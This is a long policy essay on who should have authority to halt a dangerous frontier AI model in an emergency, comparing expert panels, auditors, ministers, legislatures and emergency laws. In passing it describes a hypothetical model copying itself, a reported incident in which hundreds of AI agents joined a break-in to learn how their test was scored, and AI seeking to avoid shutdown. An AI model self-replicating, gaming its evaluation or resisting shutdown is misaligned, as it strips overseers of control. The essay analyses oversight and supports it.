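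Drawing more members makes the panel's makeup depend less on luck. Fixing the rota before any alarm is more important, because an official can't choose members for their views on an emergency that hasn't happened. Several bodies, such as the national science academies and both parties' leaders in Congress, could also share the nominations.

Experts don't always agree with the official who appoints them. The WHO's rules let the Director-General choose the emergency committee's members from an official roster, and most of them still disagreed with Tedros. But renewable terms, like those on the EU panel, give members a reason to please whoever decides on renewal, so a single longer term would be better.

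### Money and independence

Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, used to work there or hope to. Banning all of them would make the panel independent but leave its members with outdated knowledge. A more workable rule would bar anyone with shares, a contract or a pending job offer from voting, but let the panel question them as witnesses. Former employees could vote after a waiting period, except on their old company's models.

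Outside auditors have a different problem, because the companies they examine often pay them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on AI auditors, warned that such contracts can create a conflict of interest. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep the companies willing to work with them.

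The FRONTIER Act would use licensing to keep verifiers independent. A verifier would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had passed proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough fix. It could be sued over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct. The risk of losing its licence encourages a verifier to give warnings, but developers still choose which verifier to hire, and so few of them exceed the bill's size threshold that losing one client could ruin a verifier.

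California's experts suggested that officials consider choosing companies' auditors for them. Good evidence for this idea comes from a pollution control experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own environmental auditors. Others were randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and inspectors rechecked some of those auditors' readings. In results published in 2013, the assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

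The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Smoke is also easier to measure than the intentions of an AI model. Still, an auditor who wants to be hired again faces the same pressure in both fields, and lawmakers could adopt all the changes together for AI.

### Access before the alarm

Without access to the model, a specialist can assess it no better than a well-informed member of the public. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would assess its models, but on narrower terms than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research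 group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. These are fair points about a new programme, but in an emergency, an assessor who needs the company's permission depends on the party with the most to lose from a halt.

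Time is short even for people with inside access. Three outside researchers investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A panel with one night would have to be even less thorough.

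Specialists should get the access they need long before an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would give its verifiers a legal right to access and require them to describe any important limits on it in their reports. The Secretary could then weigh a refusal of access as evidence. A public panel could draw on the verifiers' files and keep on call two or three members who already knew each major model.

### How much risk to accept

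Even a well-chosen panel with full access has no special authority to say how much danger the public should tolerate. The mpox committee's members argued about virology, but some were also weighing the spread of the disease against the harm of stigma, and expertise in infectious diseases doesn't settle that trade-off.

One reply is that legislators can set the threshold and leave the panel to estimate the probability. If Congress said that a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe justifies a halt, the panel would only have to judge whether the chance was that high. Members would still differ, so the law would also need a method for combining their estimates. A member who believed the chance was 4 per cent, but thought Congress had set the threshold too high, could also report 6 per cent to bring about a halt. Asking members to estimate the chances of several separate events, before anyone discusses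 a halt, would make such misreporting harder, and the panel could later compare each member's estimates with what happened.

Giving a panel power over only a very short halt would also help. Suppose one member thinks that missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary 90-day halt, and another thinks it is only 9 times as bad. If both compare expected harms, the first would halt the model if the chance of danger were above 1 per cent, and the second only if it were above 10 per cent. At 2 per cent they would disagree, even though they accept the same evidence.

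Now suppose the panel can halt the model for only three days, and that a false three-day halt does a thirtieth of the harm. The two members' thresholds for halting fall to about 0.03 and 0.4 per cent, so both would vote to halt at a 2 per cent risk. This assumes that three days are enough to contain the danger or to get a longer order. If they are, much of the argument about acceptable risk can wait until the week after the panel's Friday night vote, when somebody with a public mandate could decide whether to extend the halt.

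## The case for elected officials

How much danger to accept in exchange for better medicines or cheaper software is a question of values, which AI expertise doesn't settle. Voters normally settle such questions through people they can remove from office, and this is the best argument for giving elected officials the decision.

In a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", as Giella reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). He would rather risk an unnecessary halt than miss a necessary one, and Vermonters who disagree with that judgement can vote him out.

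Elected leaders can also deal with the consequences of a halt in ways a panel can't. They can find money for a hospital that has lost a tool it relied on, or ask another government to stop the same model.

### Alex Sobel's last-resort powers

An American cabinet secretary is appointed, but a British Secretary of State is nearly always an elected member of Parliament. In Britain, a single official can therefore also be elected.

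Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed giving such a minister the power to halt AI systems. His clause, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer network, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks include large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, and large-scale harm to human life.

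The clause doesn't require the minister to consult any specialist. Because "reasonable grounds" is a fairly low standard, a minister could side with two worried experts against eight calm ones if the two had sensible reasons.

Parliament would consider the halt only after it was ordered. Within seven days the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The clause provides for no vote and sets no expiry date, so a halt could continue even if the debate went badly for the minister. MPs could still criticise the minister harshly, which may be enough to deter a frivolous order.

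Supporters seem to expect the clause to cover more than its wording does. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told followers on X that the clause would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. But the clause covers only systems available to many people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. A model still in development would usually be available to neither group, so the Friday-night model would fall outside this proposal too.

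### What the British government did instead

The government had not endorsed Sobel's clause when MPs debated it with other amendments on 16 June. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* quotes him calling it a "democratically accountable means" of halting a runaway system.

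That month ministers were exploring a narrower measure, powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents as a way to understand AI security incidents and stop them from recurring. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies, test their systems and sanction those that refuse.

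Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, gives a more modest account of the AI clause that MPs debated in late November. His article *Cyber security* describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister to name an incident that the clause would cover, and the minister replied that he might need to answer by letter. That is not promising, since he might have to apply the clause at short notice.

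Investigative powers of this kind could help a minister make a better decision, but someone would still need the authority to stop a model. Prime Minister Andy Burnham may want a larger part in such decisions. On 30 November he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The day before, the government's AI Security Institute had written to warn him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, as Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reported. If Parliament created a halt power, a minister would be unlikely to use it without Burnham's agreement, even if the law did not require it.

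A British switch would also have limited reach because British firms depend on foreign technology. The title of Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) sums up this objection. If a dangerous model runs in Virginia, a minister in London can at most cut off British access to it. British voters can vote out their MPs, but they have no vote on the American official who could stop the model.

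### When a leader doesn't believe in the danger

An elected leader can decide against a halt because of an opinion of AI formed before seeing any evidence. On 14 September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. He was responding to AI executives who had called for a slower pace. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. That is a reasonable question about the executives' motives, but it doesn't address whether they are right.

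Trump's administration had nevertheless suspended two Anthropic models three months earlier, mainly because it feared hacking. A president who worries about hackers but not about runaway AI might act quickly on a hacking alarm and dismiss an equally well-supported alarm about runaway AI. He would probably dismiss the Friday-night alarm, which was about a model that copied itself.

Sanders, by contrast, said in his December speech, "I am not an expert," and urged Congress to listen to people who are, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He then quoted the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both fear the worst. When experts disagree, even a politician who sincerely promises to follow them can choose which ones to follow.

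Elections make this arrangement legitimate, but they come years apart and cover many subjects. A voter who thinks the President is wrong about AI may still vote for him because of his tax policy. Requiring leaders to answer a panel's warning in writing would be a useful addition, because a sceptical leader would have to explain why that particular warning was mistaken.

### Germany's reactors, 2011

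Chancellor Angela Merkel faced a similar choice after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Within four days she announced that Germany's seven oldest nuclear reactors would shut down for three months while the government reviewed their safety. The reactors had not malfunctioned, and Merkel's government had extended their working lives only the previous autumn.

The government's reactor safety experts reported in May that German plants were better protected against flooding and power cuts than Fukushima had been, though some older ones had little protection against an airliner crash. A second commission on the ethics, whose members included clergy and social scientists, recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. Merkel, a physicist by training, told parliament in June that people could accept the remaining risk only if convinced it would never materialise. On 30 June the Bundestag,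 the lower house, voted 513 to 79 for a phase-out, and the seven reactors never restarted.

Merkel's decision to close nuclear reactors is one of the clearest examples of elected leaders treating acceptable risk as a question of values. She acted within days, and elected representatives of nearly every party later approved. But her critics suspected that she was trying to save her party in a state election on 27 March, which it lost. German courts later ruled that the order closing two of the reactors was unlawful, partly because officials had not given the owner a hearing first.

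In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal plants replaced much of the electricity lost in the shutdown and that their pollution killed about 1,100 additional people a year. Elected officials are supposed to weigh such harms, but voters saw Fukushima on television, while the deaths from coal pollution went largely unnoticed. Halting a medical AI model might cause the same kind of unseen harm.

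### Approval within seven days

Legislatures are too slow to order most emergency halts, but they can decide whether one continues. The United Kingdom's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, already works this way. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, the government can make temporary regulations with the force of law. These can ban specified activities or let officials seize property. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can act alone if waiting would cause serious delay.

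The government must show the regulations to Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse seven days after that unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. If Parliament isn't due to sit within five days, the monarch must summon it.

If a minister used the Act to halt the Friday-night model and put the regulations before Parliament on Monday, the halt would end the following Sunday unless both Houses had voted for it. If MPs were too divided or too busy to vote, the model could run again. The unelected Lords could also end a halt that elected MPs wanted to keep, by not approving it.

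An AI attack on the electricity grid would probably count as an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but one strange test result might not. British governments have also been reluctant to use the Act's emergency powers, and even for Covid-19 they relied on public health law instead. England's first lockdown began under that law on 26 March 2020, but the Commons didn't vote on it until 4 May. MPs could hardly undo more than five weeks of lockdown, so most of the value of ratification comes from a short deadline.

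The seven-day vote would be a weaker check in Britain than it looks, because the government usually controls the Commons and MPs would rarely defeat their own ministers during a crisis. MPs would still hear the reasons for the halt and vote on the record, and a government that expected to lose might drop the halt before the vote.

Secret evidence is a harder problem, because ministers can't hand the logs of a dangerous model to about 1,400 members of two Houses. Another amendment in the June debate, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have sent sensitive material from reports on foreign cyber threats to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. A small cross-party group could similarly read the logs over a weekend and tell colleagues whether the logs supported the minister's account, though most members would then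 have to vote on the group's word.

### The US National Emergencies Act

America's general emergency law has the opposite default. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the President declares an emergency and names the existing laws he wants to use. The emergency lasts a year, and he can renew it every year without a vote. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors have renewed it for more than four decades.

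Congress can end an emergency by passing a joint resolution, but the President can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if all 100 senators vote, 34 of them can keep the emergency in force. Under a ratification rule, the President would instead need a majority in each chamber to continue the emergency.

The difference was clear in 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, with 12 Republican senators joining the Democrats, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. Congress tried again that autumn, with the same result. In Britain, such votes would have ended the government's emergency powers within days.

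The 1976 Act doesn't itself authorise an AI halt. Declaring an emergency only makes powers in other laws available, and Congress wrote none of them for frontier models. Presidents most often use a 1977 law on economic sanctions, which requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. That requirement would be hard to apply to a model made in San Francisco.

The FRONTIER Act also uses time limits, but the Secretary of Commerce, not Congress, would renew an order. Adding a vote in Congress at the end of the first 45 days would not slow the initial halt. The vote would need its own fast procedure, because otherwise a minority of senators could end a halt by filibustering, as they can with most measures that lack 60 supporters.

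### Sanders's bill and his declaration

Sanders used the word "emergency" in his December speech, but it had none of these legal effects. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the President can formally declare a national emergency under the 1976 Act. No vote followed the speech, which had only political force.

Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and presented it on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years.

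Congress would order the first halt itself by passing the law. Nobody would have to find that any particular model was dangerous, so the halt would avoid the argument over test results but would also stop safe models. A new cabinet-level agency would then enforce the ban, and a board of experts would only advise it.

The agency would have to interpret the bill's definition of superintelligence, which includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some specialists would say that today's best models already qualify, and others that they are nowhere near. The head of the agency would have to choose, so the bill's effect would soon depend on one appointed official, even though elected legislators had voted for it.

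The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. It would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Who must agree to end a halt

When experts are deadlocked, the default usually determines whether a halt continues. The model goes back into use if the halt needs renewal, but stays off if the halt lasts until somebody lifts it. A law that specifies who can start a halt but not how it ends is therefore incomplete.

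Sanders's pause would end once the new agency had its rules in place. A President who disliked the pause could appoint someone to write weak rules quickly, and one who liked it could leave the agency unfinished. A bill Sanders introduced in March, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would give Congress more control. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress enacted AI safeguards.

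In Australia, independent MP Andrew Gee introduced a similar proposal, the AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill, on 7 September. The Cowra Guardian (2026) reports that the bill would require certain advanced systems to have a means of shutdown and would let the government intervene in serious circumstances. It would also stop new AI data centres and major expansions until Parliament had created safeguards and expressly ended the ban. The bill had no date for further debate, and few private members' bills become law.

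Requiring a legislature's vote to end a ban makes it hard to abandon quietly. But the ban could also outlast the reasons for it because legislators are busy or want something in exchange for their votes. That may be tolerable when the ban covers a building programme, but if it covers a single model that turned out to be harmless, a mistake that should have lasted a weekend would become permanent.

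The most demanding test for lifting a ban comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published in October 2025. Its signatories included Hinton and Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. They asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", which would in effect give scientists and the public each a veto over lifting the ban.

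If superintelligence could kill everyone, people who never agreed to the risk deserve more than a promise from the company taking it. Scientists can judge whether the safety methods work, and the public can judge whether the remaining danger is worth it. But the statement is only a few lines long and doesn't define "broad consensus" or say who would measure it.

Small differences in that definition would have large effects. Suppose ten specialists review a halted model, and each would clear a safe model 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 30 per cent of the time. If they judge independently and all ten must agree, they would clear only 35 per cent of safe models. If eight votes are enough, they would clear 93 per cent of safe models and still only about 0.2 per cent of dangerous ones. Real specialists are less independent. If three of the ten distrusted every frontier model on principle,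 no halted model would be released even under the eight-vote rule.

The statement's test suits a ban on a technology that doesn't yet exist, where waiting a few extra years might be justified. It would be a poor rule for the Friday-night halt. A halt on one model should end when the reason for it is gone, but under this test the developer could show that an engineer had caused the copying by mistake and still have to wait years for scientists to agree about AI in general.

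### Delay, partisanship and lobbying

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation. The same caution could be fatal in an emergency, which is why most proposals let an official act first. Legislatures can move quickly when they want to. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it was law by 25 March. But nearly everyone already agreed that the pandemic was an emergency, and six days is too long if a model is copying itself. Letting legislators ratify a halt afterwards avoids the delay, but only if someone else has already started the halt.

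It does nothing when no one orders a halt. Sobel's clause would help a little, because it would require the minister to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies. A stronger rule would let a set number of legislators from more than one party demand, within days, a written answer to a specific warning.

Partisanship could distort the decision in either direction. A majority might support a halt because it dislikes the company's politics, or oppose one because the other party's President ordered it. So far AI hasn't divided politicians along party lines. Sobel's 11 supporters included Labour and Conservative MPs, and a Democrat and a Republican jointly introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The 2019 border votes, in which most Republican senators stayed loyal to Trump, suggest that this wouldn't last once a halt became closely tied to one President. Requiring a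 supermajority to extend a halt would make a partisan one harder to prolong, but it would also let a partisan minority end a justified one.

Lobbying is probably the most serious of the three objections, because elected officials need campaign money and AI companies have plenty. In The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*, Sanders complains of "hundreds of millions of dollars" in contributions and lobbying. With a ratification deadline, lobbyists would know which week to spend that money.

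Defenders of elected control can reply that companies also lobby appointed officials, as they did before the June suspension, and that a recorded vote is much easier to trace than a phone call. Money also doesn't always win. In the November midterms, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to Giella. But few people would notice how their senator voted on a disputed test log the way they notice a data centre near their homes, which gives a company more room to buy influence over such a vote.

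The same problem weakens the claim that voters will hold leaders responsible for both kinds of mistake. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American counties' votes for President with federal spending on natural disasters. They reported in 2009 that voters rewarded the President's party for relief spending but not for prevention spending, even though a dollar of prevention saved about $15 in later damage. If voters treat AI the same way, a leader who halts a dangerous model in time can expect anger from its customers and very little credit from voters.

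## How AI scientists disagree and how a split can be turned into a decision

Some specialists think an AI catastrophe is hundreds of times more likely than others do, and weeks of argument barely bring them closer. An official deciding on a halt needs to know whether the danger is likely enough to justify the losses from stopping the model, and experts can help her judge that without agreeing with each other.

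### What AI researchers say when asked for a number

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues, and that about one in ten replied.

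AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

The spread is clearer in the previous round, from 2023. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, looked at 1,321 answers to the same question and found that the middle 90 per cent of them ran from 0 to 70 per cent. The median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2. By the next round the median had doubled, but the mean had risen by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a small change of opinion may have moved the median from 5 to 10.

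Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends the result as robust because the median was 5 per cent for most versions and 10 per cent for one. That difference is small beside a spread from 0 to 70 per cent, but it would still matter to an official whose cut-off was 7 per cent.

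The respondents may not be typical, because researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to and the sample probably contains too few of them. The answers also predate the events of 2026. The news site Cybernews polled researchers in October 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, but reached only 103. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent of them found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 per cent found it not at all plausible.

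We can't infer what a researcher wants done from a high estimate of extinction risk. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which pace of development over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on another survey, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main worry in their own words. Only 3 per cent named a threat to human existence. The two surveys used different samples and methods, so they don't contradict each other. But somebody who firmly believed in a 10 per cent chance of extinction would probably mention it first, so some researchers may not hold their estimates very firmly.

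### Ten per cent of what, and by when?

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. It puts the same questions to "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, ending two days before the Fable 5 order.

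The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If it progresses rapidly, the figures are 1 and 10 per cent. So two experts who agree about what a very capable AI would do could still give quite different forecasts because they disagree about when it would arrive.

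Forecasts are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the general public. Members of each group may disagree a good deal among themselves. An earlier paper on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

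In late 2025, MIT researchers surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. This is far higher than the Institute's 1 per cent, but the study's threshold for a catastrophe was also much lower: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

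Those experts also disagreed about what to fear. Each could pick three main concerns, but only 26.8 per cent of them picked the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Researchers often call their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)", where p stands for probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean literal extinction by it while others include lesser disasters, and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. An official who hears "10 per cent" therefore has to ask which outcome it refers to and by what date. She also can't apply the figure directly to the Friday-night model. A 10 per cent risk from all AI this century does not imply a 10 per cent risk from that model, and halting it would leave most of the century's risk in place.

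### Tools or agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why experts' risk estimates differ. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, so the survey measures attitudes rather than probability estimates.

The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people control, and they tended to say that catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. Even so, 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought those risks were generally overstated, so some people evidently believed both.

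One of the statements, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly," bears directly on a halt, and 35 per cent of respondents agreed with it. Academics averaged 2.93 on the scale and safety researchers 1.29, though there were only about ten safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme that supported the study. Two people who interpret the test in the same way may still disagree about how soon to halt, because someone who believes the off switch will always work has little reason to hurry, while someone who doubts it may want a halt at once.

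Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of his respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an advanced AI would seek certain things, such as staying switched on, whatever its goal. Those who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

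His own experiment also counts somewhat against the explanation. He gave each respondent one of four short readings, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that mentioned no extreme risks, and opinions barely changed whichever one they read. But respondents read for only five minutes, and only 87 finished the survey, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces academics' caution to the "AI winters", periods when researchers had a reputation for overpromising. Afterwards the field came to prefer rigorous results to predictions, while futurists relied on abstract arguments because they had nothing else to go on. The paper adds that discussing the danger now takes much less speculation because so many capabilities already exist.

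### Hinton, LeCun and Marcus

The best-known scientists are at least as far apart as the survey respondents. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates ranging from 0 per cent, by Yann LeCun, to almost 100 per cent, with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50 per cent. LeCun and Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio for the same line of research, so neither can accuse the other of not understanding the technology.

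In September 2026, however, Hinton gave a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone, potentially within a decade, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. The shorter period may explain part of the difference. Hinton has previously said that his own estimate is above 50 per cent, but that he quotes a lower one to allow for colleagues who disagree. If an official averages this adjusted figure with his colleagues' figures, she counts their views twice. To avoid this, she should ask each expert for the estimate they would give if they had never heard anyone else's.

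Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, agrees with LeCun that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence on their own. But LeCun has dismissed warnings of extinction as nonsense, whereas in 2023 Marcus signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause and told the Senate that the country needed an AI agency. Marcus worries about careless use of unreliable systems, which can do damage without being very intelligent. An official who picked both men as her "sceptics" might get one vote for a halt and one against.

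### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI, to see whether discussion could settle their differences. The concerned participants were all specialists in the subject, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how they spent about eight weeks reading background material, arguing with each other and looking for the questions their disagreement depended on.

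At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 per cent. At the end, the figures were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent, so the concerned group's median was still well over 100 times the sceptics' median.

The two sides seem to have started from different assumptions. A lack of information can't be the main explanation for their disagreement, because both had weeks to study each other's case. The sceptics expected change to be slow and wanted strong evidence before accepting an unprecedented claim. The concerned scientists thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise. Neither assumption is silly, and a few more documents won't refute either.

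The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future, so a good part of their dispute is about timing. Both thought AI quite likely to cause severe harm within 1,000 years, with medians of 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) describes this long-run similarity as one of the study's most thought-provoking conclusions.

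The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, the testing organisation, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. That is close to what the auditor reports in the Friday-night case. Yet the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about 1 point. This figure is an average across both possible answers, and a clear yes might narrow the gap more.

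The group had only twenty-two people, and the most capable models in early 2023 were far weaker than today's. Still, if eight weeks of paid, friendly argument hardly changed anyone's views, a weekend of conference calls with a developer's lawyers listening won't produce a consensus.

### One incident and the long run

An emergency halt concerns one model and one set of logs, so experts ought to find it easier to agree about than forecasts for 2100. Some evidence supports this. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants in the Institute's 2022 tournament agreed significantly more about nearer-term AI developments than about AI risks, though their forecasts still differed noticeably. In the 2026 panel, experts and superforecasters were fairly close on whether AI would cause a deadly or very costly event by 2050, at 62 and 70 per cent. Nobody seems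 to have directly measured how much experts disagree about a single AI incident while it is happening.

Investigators can establish quite precisely what happened in an incident after the fact. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test was being scored. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* repeats these figures, and I have seen no expert dispute them. But the investigators reported in late August, about six weeks after the attack, and a decision on an emergency halt can't wait that long.

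Experts' general views of AI will also affect how they interpret a particular case. When reading the same ambiguous log, an expert who thinks of AI as a tool will look for an engineer's configuration mistake, while one who thinks of it as an agent will look for signs of intent.

### Five estimates and one decision

Suppose that on Saturday five experts have read the Friday-night logs. They put the chance that leaving the model running will lead to disaster at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 40 per cent. A halt would cost 1 unit, say $100 million, and would avert a loss of 50 units if the danger is real.

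A halt is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is greater than the loss from halting divided by the loss it would avert, which here is 1/50, or 2 per cent. Weather forecasters use the same rule to advise whether to salt a road before a possible frost. The rule matches the earlier formula F / (F + M), with F at 1 and M at 49. M is 49 because failing to halt loses 50 units but saves the 1 that a halt would have lost.

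It is natural for the official to ask the five whether disaster is more likely than not, but that is the wrong question. All of them will answer no, yet three will answer yes if she asks whether the chance is above 2 per cent. A panel deciding by majority would therefore leave the model running after the first question and halt it after the second, even though nobody had changed an estimate.

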